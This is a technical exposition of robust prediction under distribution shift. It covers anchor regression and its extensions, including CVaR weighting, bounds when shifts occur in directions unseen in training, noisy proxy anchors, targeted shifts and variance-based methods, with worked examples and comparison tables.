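Sometimes no single γ works well because the robustness set has the wrong shape. In Londschien's example, one predictor has common shifts of ±1 and another has rare shifts of ±3. Anchor regression treats the two predictors alike, so at the γ of 10 needed to cover the rare shifts, the set is a circle of radius 3.

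Giving each environment equal weight in the penalty may help. Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise this when environments differ greatly in size, since a few large ones can otherwise dominate. If the data in Londschien's example come from two large hospitals and two small ones, equal weights turn the circle into an ellipse, and γ = 2 is enough to cover all four shifts. But if they come from 100 equally large hospitals, ten of which have the rare shifts, this changes nothing because the weights are already equal.

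Londschien's *CVaR anchor regression* handles both cases. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average of a quantity over its worst cases. The method minimizes

E[(R − P_A R)²] + γ CVaR_α((P_A R)²),

where the second term averages the squared mean errors over only the worst fraction α of the data. With α = 1 this is ordinary anchor regression. With α = 0.1, the penalty depends on the 10% of the data from the environments where the predictor's average error is largest.

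Londschien proves that for every b, this objective equals the worst-case risk over a set C_{α,γ}, under the same linear model as before. The set is a union of ellipsoids, one for each way of reweighting the training data so that no observation has more than 1/α times its original weight. Each ellipsoid is determined by the average squared shift under its reweighting. The proof applies the earlier argument to each ellipsoid and takes the largest result. Lowering α at a fixed γ never removes a shift from the set, and the set always lies inside the one for ordinary anchor regression with a penalty of γ/α.

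When there are finitely many environments and α is no larger than the smallest environment's share of the data, the set is the *convex hull* of the training shifts and their negatives (the smallest convex set containing them), scaled by √γ. With γ = 1, it reaches exactly as far as the training shifts. In the example, it is a diamond with corners at ±1 in the first predictor and ±3 in the second. Its area is 6, compared with about 28 for the circle, but both contain only combinations of the training shifts.

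The gain in accuracy follows from the example's equations. Neither predictor affects Y, but each reflects a different hidden cause of it:

- X₁ = δ₁ + H₁ + ε₁
- X₂ = δ₂ + H₂ + ε₂
- Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε₃

Here δ is the environment's shift. The hidden causes and the noise in X have variance 1, and the noise in Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones. This gives the following weights and risks:

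| Method | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Risk, common environments | Risk, rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 0.15, 0.15 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| Equal weights for four environments, γ = 2 | 0.33, 0.09 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

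Ordinary anchor regression performs best in the rare environments at γ = 5, and CVaR anchor regression outperforms that setting in both kinds of environment. CVaR anchor regression can keep relying on X₁, which never shifts much, while reducing the weight on X₂. Equal weighting does almost as well here, as long as the rare shifts come from small environments.

The advantage disappears if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. Londschien shows that lowering α then has exactly the same effect as multiplying γ by a constant, which is about 4.4 for normal shifts and α = 0.1, so the analyst could get the same predictor from ordinary anchor regression with less sampling error.

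Lowering α makes the estimated weight less precise, by an amount that depends on whether γ or the overall penalty is held fixed. For a model with one normally distributed anchor, Londschien's formula implies that lowering α from 1 to 0.1 at γ = 1 raises the variance of the estimated weight by 57%, almost entirely because the penalty becomes stronger. If γ is lowered at the same time to keep the overall penalty constant, the variance rises by only about 2% at α = 0.1 and about 16% at α = 0.01. In simulations of three models with non-elliptical shifts or a nonlinear outcome, smaller values of α reduced both the typical risk and the risk in unlucky samples when there were at least 1,000 observations. With fewer observations, smaller values sometimes increased the risk in one of the three models.

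Small environments weaken the penalty in both methods, because each environment's mean error is partly due to chance. If every environment has n observations, the effective penalty is about γ/(1 + (γ − 1)/n). With 20 patients per hospital, the γ of 10 that ordinary anchor regression needs in Londschien's example would act like a γ of about 7.

CVaR anchor regression can guard against the rare shifts with a smaller γ, but it is more sensitive to chance in another way. A small or noisy hospital may be among the worst cases only because its average error happened to be large in the sample. Londschien suggests subtracting from each squared mean error an estimate of the part due to chance. This removes the bias but makes the objective non-convex, so an algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

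## Shifts in directions that never occurred in training

CVaR anchor regression, like every other method so far, protects only against combinations of shifts that occurred in training. Overcoming this limit requires an extra assumption or new data in which the missing shifts occur, not just a better algorithm or a larger sample.

### Two models with the same training data

Suppose two hospitals differ only in their dosing policies. X₁ is a patient's dose, and X₂ is the level of some substance in the patient's blood:

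- X₁ = A + ε₁
- X₂ = ε₂

The anchor A is +1 or −1, and ε₁, ε₂ and a further noise term u are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Two models of the outcome are possible:

- Model 1: Y = X₁ + X₂ + u. The substance itself raises Y.
- Model 2: Y = X₁ + ε₂ + u. An unrecorded illness, ε₂, raises both the substance and Y, and the substance does nothing.

X₂ equals ε₂ in every training patient, so the two models produce exactly the same data.

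Anchor regression gives both predictors a weight of 1 for every γ. The error is then u, which has the same average in both hospitals, and no other weights make either part of the objective smaller. This independence from γ is called anchor stability, and it correctly implies that the risk stays constant under any shift in X₁. But stable coefficients are causal effects only if an anchor acts directly on every predictor, and none acts directly on X₂.

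Now a third hospital gives every patient a drug that adds s to the level of the substance. A predictor with weight 1 on X₁ and b on X₂ has these risks:

- Model 1: 1 + (1 − b)² + (1 − b)²s²
- Model 2: 1 + (1 − b)² + b²s²

For s = 10:

| Weight on X₂ | Risk in model 1 | Risk in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anchor regression, any γ) | 1 | 101 |
| 1/2 | 26.25 | 26.25 |
| 0 | 102 | 2 |

A weight of 1/2 has the lowest worst-case risk, but that risk is 26.25, far above the risk of 1 that was achievable in training. Nonlinear predictors can't avoid a large risk either. The new hospital's values of X₁ and X₂ have the same distribution under both models, so any predictor makes the same predictions under both, while the average of Y differs by s. The average prediction must be wrong by at least s/2 in one of the models, which makes the risk there at least s²/4.

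With b = 1, the errors at the new hospital are centred on 0 in model 1 and on −10 in model 2, so the outcome of even one patient there would nearly settle which model is correct. The only problem is that the predictor has to be chosen before anyone sees such a patient.

### What the training data determine

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, extend this argument to any number of predictors. Their model is X = A + η and Y = βᵀX + ξ, where β holds the causal coefficients and A is now the shift itself. Hidden confounders may make the noise terms η and ξ correlated. One training environment, the reference, has no shift. Shifts act only on the predictors, which is a more restrictive assumption than anchor regression makes.

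Two versions of this model are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same means, variances and covariances of X and Y in every training environment. Comparing a shifted environment e with the reference environment 0 shows which versions are equivalent:

E[XₑYₑ] − E[X₀Y₀] = E[AₑAₑᵀ] β.

The data therefore determine β only along the directions in which the training environments shifted. Adding any vector α perpendicular to all of those directions to β leaves the right-hand side unchanged, and a compensating change in the confounding keeps the distribution of the data the same in every other respect. In the example, going from model 2 to model 1 raises the coefficient of X₂ from 0 to 1 and lowers the covariance between X₂ and ξ from 1 to 0.

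The example has many more equivalent models than two. For any number c, the model Y = X₁ + cX₂ + (1 − c)ε₂ + u fits the training data equally well, and a shift of s in X₂ then adds (c − b)²s² to the risk. If c could be any number at all, every predictor would have an infinite worst-case risk. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that β has a length (the square root of its summed squares) of at most C. Write β_S for the part of β that the training data determine. The remaining part then has a length of at most

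C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²).

They split the test shifts in the same way. Along the directions seen in training, the squared size of a shift may be up to γ times a reference matrix M_seen, which could be the average squared training shift. Along a set of unseen directions, the columns of a matrix R, it may be up to γ′. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the worst-case risk of a predictor b over all of these shifts and all equivalent models:

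R₀(b) + γ (β_S − b)ᵀ M_seen (β_S − b) + γ′ (C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)²,

where R₀(b) is the risk in the reference environment.

The last term arises because a shift v changes the error by (β − b)ᵀv. The unseen part of β could point in any direction. In the worst case, it points opposite to b, and the distance between them is the sum of their lengths.

As shifts in seen directions get stronger (larger γ), the best achievable risk levels off, because a predictor can match β_S in those directions and make the γ term zero. No b makes the γ′ term zero, because C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖ is always at least C_ker. The risk therefore grows at least in proportion to γ′, the square of the unseen shift's size.

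### When to ignore a predictor

Kostin and colleagues call the b that minimizes this expression the *worst-case robust predictor*. This predictor is almost the same as anchor regression when γ′ is close to zero. As γ′ grows, it relies less on the unseen directions, and beyond a threshold it gives them no weight.

In the blood-substance example, suppose C_ker = 1, so that c can be anything from −1 to 1. The best weight on X₂ is then (1 − s²)/(1 + s²) for s below 1, and 0 for any larger shift:

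| Size of shift in X₂ (s) | Best weight on X₂ | Worst-case risk, best weight | Worst-case risk, anchor regression (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| 10 | 0 | 102 | 401 |

Ignoring X₂ doubles the risk in the training hospitals, from 1 to 2, because X₂ helps to predict Y there. But it cuts the worst-case risk at s = 10 by about three quarters.

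For large shifts, the best weight is the midpoint of the range of possible coefficients. That midpoint was 1/2 with two models. It is 0 here because the bound on length is symmetric around zero, so the substance could equally be harmful or protective. An analyst who knew that c lay between 0 and 1 should keep a weight of 1/2. Ignoring unseen directions is therefore right only when the analyst has no idea of the sign of the effect.

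The choice of C also matters a great deal. The training data can show that C is too small, if β_S alone is longer than C, but not that it is large enough. Length depends on units, so recording the substance in milligrams instead of grams changes which coefficients a given C allows.

### Anchor regression and least squares under unseen shifts

For both anchor regression and least squares, the worst-case risk rises linearly with γ′, with slope (C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)². For the worst-case robust predictor, the slope is eventually C_ker². In the blood-substance example, the slope is 4 for anchor regression and least squares, and eventually 1 for the robust predictor. The anchor penalty does not directly limit the weights in unseen directions.

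The penalty can even increase those weights. Suppose two predictors both reflect a hidden cause of Y, and only X₁ shifted in training:

- X₁ = A + H + ε₁
- X₂ = H + ε₂
- Y = H + ε₃

With all variances equal to 1, least squares gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.20 and 0.40. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives them weights of 0.08 and 0.46, because it uses X₁ less and so needs X₂ for information about H. If X₂ later shifts by s, this adds 0.21s² to the risk of anchor regression and 0.16s² to that of least squares. Protecting the predictor against the shifts seen in training has therefore made it more vulnerable to a shift in X₂, which did not occur in training. Kostin and colleagues also found that anchor regression did worse than least squares on gene-expression data once shifts in unseen directions appeared, a test covered with the other field data below.

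Their simulations used 15 predictors and seven environments, one of them the reference. Each of the other six had a random shift, which left nine of the 15 dimensions unseen. Anchor regression used the correct γ. When the test shifts stayed within the seen directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off, while that of least squares kept rising. They then fixed γ at 40 and added shifts in two unseen directions, with γ′ between 0 and 2. All three errors rose linearly with γ′, but those of anchor regression and least squares rose much more steeply than that of the worst-case robust predictor, which stayed close to the theoretical minimum.

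These results confirm the formulas, but they don't show how often the problem is this serious in practice. The simulations were designed to use the most damaging causal coefficients consistent with the training data, and the worst-case robust predictor received the correct γ′.

### Newer methods with the same limit

Two methods from 2026 drop other assumptions of anchor regression. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) doesn't assume a causal model, linear or otherwise. The method compares the second moments of two training environments, which are the averages of all squares and products of the variables. Its robustness set contains every distribution whose second moments exceed the training average by at most γ/2 times a measure of the difference between the two environments. One can again compute the worst-case risk over this set from training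 data.

The set still extends only in directions where the two environments differ. If the second moments involving X₂ are the same in both, a shift of 10 in X₂ is outside the set for every γ. The limit for large γ is then not unique, as Berarducci and colleagues note.

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, use data from a single environment and create artificial ones by reweighting observations according to their predicted values. They assume that Y is a function of X plus noise that is independent of that function. Under a further orthogonality condition, the method recovers the causal function, apparently without any shift in the training data.

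The blood-substance example shows why the method needs the extra condition to recover the causal function. Both models satisfy the noise assumption and produce the same data, so the method must give the same answer for both. It picks the most accurate predictor whose expected squared error is the same at every predicted value, which here is X₁ + X₂. This is the causal function in model 1 but not in model 2, so the conditions for recovering the causal function must fail in model 2.

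The robustness guarantee of Yang and colleagues doesn't need the orthogonality condition, but it covers a different class of changes, those produced by reweighting. Reweighting changes how common each kind of patient is but not the distribution of Y given X. In model 2, the new drug changes that distribution, because the same blood level now indicates a milder illness. Yang and colleagues propose combining their penalty with DRIG, so that each covers shifts the other misses. Neither covers changes to the distribution of Y given X in directions unseen in training.

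### Assuming that few predictors matter

One can assume that most of the coefficients are zero, instead of limiting their size. Fewer instruments than predictors can then be enough to identify the coefficients, as Schur, Pfister and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Experiments, Few Repetitions, Unpaired Data, and Sparse Effects*. Pfister and Peters (2022), in *Identifiability of Sparse Causal Effects using Instrumental Variables*, give conditions under which there can be as few instruments as there are predictors that affect Y.

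If only one of three predictors affects Y, and the training shifts occur in two directions that each move all three predictors, the coefficient vectors that fit the data form a line. The true vector is usually the only one on that line with two zero coefficients.

This works because the shifts moved every predictor, even if only in combination with others. It doesn't help with a predictor that never moved. Setting its coefficient to zero always fits the training data and makes the vector sparser, so the method will do this whether or not the predictor has an effect. In the blood-substance example, sparsity selects model 2 and a weight of 0 on X₂. At s = 10, this gives a risk of 2 if the sparsity assumption is right and 102 if it is wrong.

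### Knowing which mechanisms can change

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, ask the analyst for qualitative knowledge instead of a bound. The analyst draws a causal diagram that includes possible hidden confounders and lists, for each training environment, the variables whose mechanisms might differ in the new environment. A quantity is *partially transportable* if the training data and these assumptions put an upper limit on it in the new environment.

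For discrete variables, Jalaldoust and colleagues show how to compute the tightest such limit on a classifier's error. They replace each variable's hidden causes with a single random variable that selects a function from the variable's observed causes to its value. There are finitely many such functions, and the worst case is found by optimizing over their probabilities. The model must reproduce the training data, and mechanisms that the analyst assumed to be shared must have the same probabilities in both environments. A version with neural networks handles larger problems.

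*Causal robust optimization* searches for the most damaging environment that the assumptions allow, retrains the classifier on all such environments found so far, and repeats until the worst case stops getting worse. With enough data, the resulting classifier has the lowest worst-case error possible under the assumptions.

In one example, ten binary variables and a hidden factor determine Y. Another variable, W, also reflects the hidden factor. Z is an effect of Y and usually has the same value. In a new environment, the ten causes and W may behave differently, while the mechanisms for Y and Z stay the same.

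- A classifier using the causes and W has errors of 1% and 4% in the two training environments, but 90% in the worst case.
- A classifier using only the causes has an error of 20% everywhere.
- A classifier using only Z has errors of 3% and 5% in training and about 5% in the worst case. Causal robust optimization finds this one.

The best classifier here relies entirely on a consequence of Y. It is safe under the analyst's assumption that the mechanism producing Z won't change. If that assumption is false, the 5% limit no longer holds.

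Jalaldoust and colleagues also tested methods for telling handwritten digits of five and above from smaller ones. The colour of the digit agreed with the correct answer for 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other. If colour can be related to the answer in any way, ordinary training has a worst-case error of about 95%, far worse than guessing. The worst-case error is 65% for invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same best predictor in every environment, and about 25% for causal robust optimization. They note that the comparison isn't equal, since the other methods had no access to the diagram.

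A diagram resolves the ambiguity in the blood-substance example only if the analyst can rule out one of the models. If the analyst knows that the substance has no effect on Y, only model 2 remains, and a weight of 0 on X₂ is safe. If the diagram allows both an effect and a hidden illness, the ambiguity remains. Kostin and colleagues do not use a diagram, which suits cases where nobody knows enough to draw one.

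### Running the missing experiment

The most direct solution is to create the missing shift with a small trial of a drug that raises X₂. The average of Y would rise in model 1 and stay the same in model 2, so the trial would distinguish the two models. If the drug also changed the dose X₁ by a measurable amount, the analyst could still tell the models apart by subtracting the effect of the dose, which data from the existing hospitals already determine.

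With many predictors, researchers must decide which experiments to run first. Nine hospital databases give at most eight independent differences between averages, so with 100 predictors there are at least 92 dimensions in which the averages don't differ. Ailer, Hartford and Kilbertus (2023), in *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation*, consider similar problems in biology, such as using a few antibiotics to learn how thousands of gut microbes affect a disease. Each experiment reveals the part of the causal coefficient that lies in the directions in which it shifts the predictors. They prove that, with enough data, combining separate experiments gives the same result as applying all the treatments at once, which might kill the organism.

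Their algorithm chooses each round of treatments by weighing the expected information against the cost. It also tracks which coefficients are settled, bounds the error in the others, and has a stopping rule. Kostin and colleagues suggest instead finding the equivalent model under which the current predictor would do worst and using it to select the next intervention.

An experiment also has to produce a large enough shift in the missing direction. Suppose two more hospitals had the same average dose but differed by 0.02 in the average of X₂. Training would then include a shift in this direction, and in theory a large enough γ would cover a shift of 10. But the two models' predictions for the gap in average Y between the hospitals would differ by only 0.02. It would take about 40,000 patients for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

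Choosing where to collect data raises a similar problem. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to pick study sites that protect against a shift in a direction the researcher specifies. The method did best in simulations where the shift came from that direction, but the paper acknowledges that it is unrealistic to know the direction in advance. It recommends the method for threats that researchers can identify from subject knowledge. In the blood-substance example, someone would have to suspect that a drug might change X₂ before any hospital had used it.

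## Hidden or noisily measured causes of the shift

Anchor regression may protect less than intended even against a shift that occurred in training if nobody recorded the shift's cause accurately. The method treats the anchor as known, but hospitals, for example, may differ in their patients' smoking habits or socioeconomic status, and the records may contain only a rough indication of either.

Michael Oberst, Nikolaj Thams, Jonas Peters and David Sontag study this problem in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*. They keep the linear model of the original theorem but assume that the anchor A is unobserved. The analyst has only a noisy measurement of it,

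W = βA + e,

where the error e has mean zero and is independent of everything else in the model. The analyst needs W for training, but not for making predictions later. The paper calls W a proxy, which here has nothing to do with a stand-in for a target.

### One noisy measurement

Suppose there is a single anchor with variance 1, and let m be the change in the prediction error when the anchor rises by one unit. In the example of two hospitals with different dosing policies, m is 1 − b. If we write γ as 1 + λ, the anchor regression objective is the ordinary squared error plus λm².

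If the analyst uses W in place of A, the penalty applies to the part of the error that W predicts. Its average square is

E[RW]² / E[W²] = m²β² / (β² + σ²) = ρm²,

where σ² is the variance of e. The *reliability ratio* ρ is the share of the variance of W that comes from the anchor. The measurement error averages out of E[RW] but not out of E[W²], so it makes the penalty too small. The rest of the original proof still works, with λρ in place of λ. The guarantee therefore covers shifts with an average square of up to 1 + λρ instead of 1 + λ. With λ = 4 and a reliability of 0.5, that is 3 instead of 5.

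In the dosing example, an analyst who sets γ = 5 gets these results:

| Reliability | Squared shift covered | Weight on X | Worst-case risk according to the objective | Actual worst-case risk for squared shifts up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.40 | 4.20 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.59 | 3.82 | 5.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 |

As the measurement gets noisier, the predictor gets closer to least squares and looks safer. Even modest errors matter. If the records list the wrong hospital for a random 15% of patients, the same calculation gives a reliability of (1 − 0.3)², or about 0.5.

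Noise matters much less when the goal is protection against shifts of any size. Since ρm² is zero exactly when m² is zero, W and A give the same limit for large λ, given enough data. This is why a valid instrument remains valid when it is measured with noise.

### Why one measurement is not enough

An analyst who knew ρ could divide λ by it. But they can't determine ρ from one measurement of the anchor, because an accurately measured anchor with a weak influence can produce the same data as a badly measured anchor with a strong influence.

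Oberst and colleagues give an example in which X, Y and W are normally distributed, each with variance 9. The covariance is 3 between X and Y, 1 between X and W, and 2 between Y and W. These numbers are consistent with any reliability from 0.06 to 1, and more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. With λ = 5, the correct weight on X is 0.43 if the reliability is 1 and 0.97 if it is 0.1, compared with 0.33 for least squares.

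A wrong guess for the ratio can bias the estimated worst-case error in either direction. In simulations that assumed a reliability of 0.4, the estimate was too low when the true reliability was below 0.4 and too high when it was above.

With several anchors, increasing λ generally can't restore the intended robustness set, even if the analyst knows how noisy each measurement is. Suppose two uncorrelated anchors each have variance 1 and are measured with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. With λ = 4, the method covers squared shifts of 4.2 in the first and 1.8 in the second, instead of the intended 5 in both. Reaching 5 in the second requires λ = 20, which raises the first to 17, and the predictor loses accuracy by guarding against shifts that nobody expects.

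Measuring some anchors more noisily than others can also make a predictor rely on the wrong variables. In another simulation, the anchors acting on causes of Y had a reliability of 0.5, and those acting on its effects had a reliability of 0.1. Because the latter were measured so noisily, the effects of Y seemed less sensitive to shifts than they were, and anchor regression with one set of measurements gave these effects too much weight.

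### Two independent measurements

A second measurement, Z, solves the problem if its errors are independent of those in W. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with

E[RWᵀ] E[ZWᵀ]⁻¹ E[ZRᵀ].

With one anchor and Z = β′A + e′, the penalty is (mβ)(mβ′)/(ββ′) = m², the same as if A were observed. The noise averages out of every term because no measurement is multiplied by itself. The theorem then holds with the original robustness set, and the analyst does not need to estimate the reliability.

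If the same clerk made both records and repeated the same mistakes, the errors would not be independent, so E[ZW] would be too large and the penalty again too small. For instance, if W and Z each equal A plus an error, and the two errors have a covariance of 1, the penalty is half what it should be.

There is also a rank condition. W and Z must each have as many components as A, and the matrices that relate them to A must have full rank, so that every direction in which the anchor varies affects both measurements. Suppose the anchor has two independent components, income and smoking:

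- If both measurements record only income, neither contains any information about smoking. The predictor gets the intended protection against shifts in income, but only that of least squares against shifts in smoking.
- If W records only income and Z only smoking, they can't be used to check each other. E[ZW] is then zero, so the penalty isn't even defined. Together they amount to one measurement of a two-part anchor, with unknown reliability.

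The model is still protected against shifts in a missed component such as smoking, up to the size of that component's shifts in training, but the analyst can't extend this protection to larger shifts. The model has no such protection against shifts in a direction that never shifted in training.

In simulations with 150 or 500 observations, the median error with two measurements was close to that of anchor regression with the true anchor, even when the measurements were noisy. The paper reports medians because occasional very bad estimates dominated the average error at low reliability, especially with 150 observations. These bad estimates occur because the method divides by an estimate of E[ZW], which can be close to zero by chance.

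### When something is known about the coming shift

The original robustness set is centred on the training average and takes its shape from the training shifts. *Targeted anchor regression* instead lets the analyst specify the mean μ and the variance s² of the anchor after the change. With one anchor of variance 1 in training, it chooses b and an intercept a to minimize

E[R²] + (s² − 1)m² + (mμ − a)².

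Oberst and colleagues prove that this equals the expected squared error under the specified shift. The same solution minimizes the worst-case risk over a range of shifts centred on μ, or over an ellipsoid if there are several anchors. Ordinary anchor regression is the special case with μ = 0 and s² = γ.

Setting a = mμ makes the last term zero, so a change in the mean doesn't increase the risk if the analyst knows about it. Only the remaining uncertainty, s², is a reason to put less weight on X. Suppose a new hospital announces that its dosing policy will shift X by exactly 4. Then s² is 0, and the best prediction is 2X − 4, with a risk of 3. Without an intercept, the lowest risk under this shift is 4.78. If the analyst's uncertainty about the size of the shift has a standard deviation of 1, the best weight falls to 5/3 and the risk rises to 3.67.

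The gain depends on the forecast being right. If the new hospital drops its plan and keeps X at the old average, the prediction 2X − 4 is off by 4 for the average patient, and the risk is 19. Ordinary anchor regression with γ = 16, which protects against a shift of 4 in either direction, would have a risk of 4.58.

Noise causes a similar problem here. With only one measurement, the intercept corrects just a fraction ρ of the error that results when the mean of the anchor changes. Two measurements again remove the bias, and the analyst needs a forecast for only one of them. Oberst and colleagues use the coming season's temperature in this way in their test on air pollution in Chinese cities, described below.

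### Testing a model that already exists

Often the model has already been trained, perhaps by another company, and the analyst wants to know which shifts would harm it. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) search for the most damaging shift within limits that the analyst sets. The model can be nonlinear, and the search requires only its losses on labelled data from the training distribution.

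In their example, a model predicts a disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test. Doctors order it for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. The analyst represents a new testing policy by adding a number δ to the log-odds that the test is ordered. This number can be the same for everyone or differ between healthy and sick patients. A *parametric robustness set* contains every distribution produced by a δ within a chosen bound. This model performs better if testing increases slightly and worse if it increases a lot. A decrease in testing harms performance more than an equal increase.

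Without the bound, the worst policy the search finds is unrealistic because it tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. An earlier method searches for the worst-case subpopulation containing a given share of patients, and it finds the same policy whenever that share is below 27%.

Reweighting the training cases gives an estimate of the average loss under a new policy, but a few cases with huge weights may dominate it. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the average loss by a quadratic function of δ. If the model makes larger errors on tested patients than on untested patients with the same disease status, more testing raises the average loss. The covariance between loss and testing gives the slope, and a similar covariance gives the curvature. An efficient algorithm then finds the worst δ. In the linear model of anchor regression with normally distributed variables, the average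 loss is quadratic in the shift, so the approximation is exact. In other models, it gets less accurate as shifts grow.

They tested this on a classifier that infers gender from artificial images of faces, using 31 parameters to shift attributes such as baldness and lipstick. The classifier was 91.2% accurate in training conditions. Under the worst shift found with the quadratic approximation, its accuracy fell to 87.4% on average, close to the predicted 86.3%. Searching by reweighting found milder shifts, under which accuracy was 88.9%, but the predicted accuracy was 82.1% because the search tended to select shifts whose accuracy was underestimated by chance. When they allowed shifts four times as large, accuracy fell by an average of 23 percentage points.

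The test requires the analyst to observe the variables that shift and specify the right ones, so it can't be applied to a hidden anchor. Changing the log-odds also changes only how common each kind of case is. If a proxy agrees with its target in every case that can occur in training, no reweighting of those cases will make the two disagree, and the test will detect no problem however large δ is.

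*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) tests models on shifted data, such as loan applications with raised debt-to-income ratios, and limits the data's Wasserstein distance from the original. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) start from a shift already seen in a deployed model's inputs, before outcomes are available, and reproduce it on older, labelled data to estimate its effect. The same shift may come from a changed population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data, and their estimates were generally better when they modelled the two separately.

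*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compares simulated changes, such as a different scanner, with real ones. The simulation correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 83% of cases in one set of comparisons and in every case in others.

### Environments without labels

Sometimes the analyst has only pooled data from unlabelled environments, without even a noisy measurement of what caused the shift. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that it is then impossible to learn which features are invariant without further assumptions or information.

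A small example in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) illustrates why. One feature disagrees with the correct label 20% of the time in both of two environments. Another disagrees 10% of the time in the first environment and 30% in the second. With environment labels, one can easily see that the first feature is stable. In the pooled data, both features disagree 20% of the time, and the data would look the same if their roles were reversed. Two methods that try to infer the environments did worse than ordinary training in such cases.

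Yang and colleagues create artificial environments by reweighting a single dataset by predicted value. Their method depends on the shape of the distribution for the same reason. If X and Y are jointly normal, the least-squares errors are independent of X, so the method's penalty is already zero at the least-squares solution, and the method returns that solution at every penalty strength. In the dosing example with a normally distributed, unrecorded anchor, it would always give a weight of 5/3. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) instead learns transformations of the data that create useful environments. Its guarantee covers only test environments close to the ones it has learned.

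### Hidden causes in nonlinear models

Another group of methods does not assume linearity. It assumes that environments differ only in how common each value of a hidden confounder is. Given that value, the predictors, the outcome and the noisy measurement of the confounder have the same distribution in every environment. Earlier methods of this kind needed a measurement good enough to distinguish all values of the confounder.

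Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) weaken this requirement in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. In their example, several manufacturers build drones, and an inspector grades the hidden quality of the work but can't tell some levels of quality apart. They group the levels that the inspector can't distinguish. Their rank condition requires the proportions of these groups to differ sufficiently between manufacturers, so three groups require at least three manufacturers. The method also needs some data from the new manufacturer, but not its drones' flight performance.

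The inspector's grades must also reflect the differences in quality that affect flight performance, and this condition is harder to check. The same problem arises when two measurements of an anchor both miss smoking. Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest an indirect check. If better measurements or more varied manufacturers add information about the groups without improving predictions, the measurement may be missing what matters for the outcome.

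The hidden conditions usually must also have occurred in training. *When Shift Happens* (2025) notes that recent work on shifts in hidden confounders assumes the confounder's values in training overlap with those in later use. A new manufacturer with an unusual mix of good and bad workmanship would satisfy this assumption, but one whose workmanship is worse than any in the training data would not. Oberst and colleagues avoid this requirement only by assuming linearity.

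## Changes in variance, other kinds of outcome and nonlinear models

Because anchor regression penalizes only average errors, it doesn't account for differences between hospitals in how much doses vary from patient to patient. It is also designed for numerical outcomes and linear relations. Researchers have extended the method to address all three limitations, but the extensions for changes in variance keep much more of the worst-case guarantee than those for nonlinear models.

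### Learning from differences in spread

Suppose two hospitals have the same average dose. In the reference hospital, X = H + ε₂. In the other, each clinician also adds a personal preference A to the dose, so X = A + H + ε₂. This preference averages zero, has variance 2 and is unrelated to how sick the patient is. In both hospitals, Y = X + 2H + ε₃, as before.

With the hospital label as the anchor, every predictor has an average error of zero in both hospitals. The penalty is therefore zero for every b, and anchor regression gives the least-squares weight of 5/3 at every γ. The weight appears to be anchor stable, but the guarantee that comes with stability covers no shifts here, because the averages did not differ between the hospitals.

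DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), the method of Shen and colleagues, compares the environments' risks instead. If R_e(b) is the risk in environment e and R₀(b) is the risk in the reference environment, it minimizes

R₀(b) + γ Σ w_e (R_e(b) − R₀(b)),

where the weights w_e add up to 1. With γ = 0 this is least squares on the reference environment alone, and with γ = 1 it is least squares on all the data.

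In the example, the two risks differ by 2(1 − b)². With equal weights, the objective is (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1 + γ(1 − b)², which is the same objective that anchor regression minimized when the hospitals' average doses were +1 and −1. DRIG therefore gives the same weights as anchor regression did in that case, and the same protection against shifts in X.

The theorem has nearly the same form as before. Let S_e be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise in environment e, with any shift counted as part of the noise. DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all test noise v with

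E[vvᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ Σ w_e (S_e − S₀).

In the proof, the error is again a weighted sum of the noise terms, so the risk depends only on E[vvᵀ]. Substituting the upper bound on E[vvᵀ] gives the DRIG objective. The proof does not separate shift from noise, so the result also holds when a shift multiplies the noise instead of adding to it. If the environments differ only in their averages and the reference environment has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective.

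Differences in variance can add many protected directions. Shen and colleagues point out that with two environments, anchor regression can extend its protection in at most two dimensions, however many variables shifted. But the matrix S_e − S₀ can have full rank, so a single hospital in which every variable varies more, each partly independently of the others, would extend protection in every direction. This could matter a lot with nine hospital databases and more than 100 predictors.

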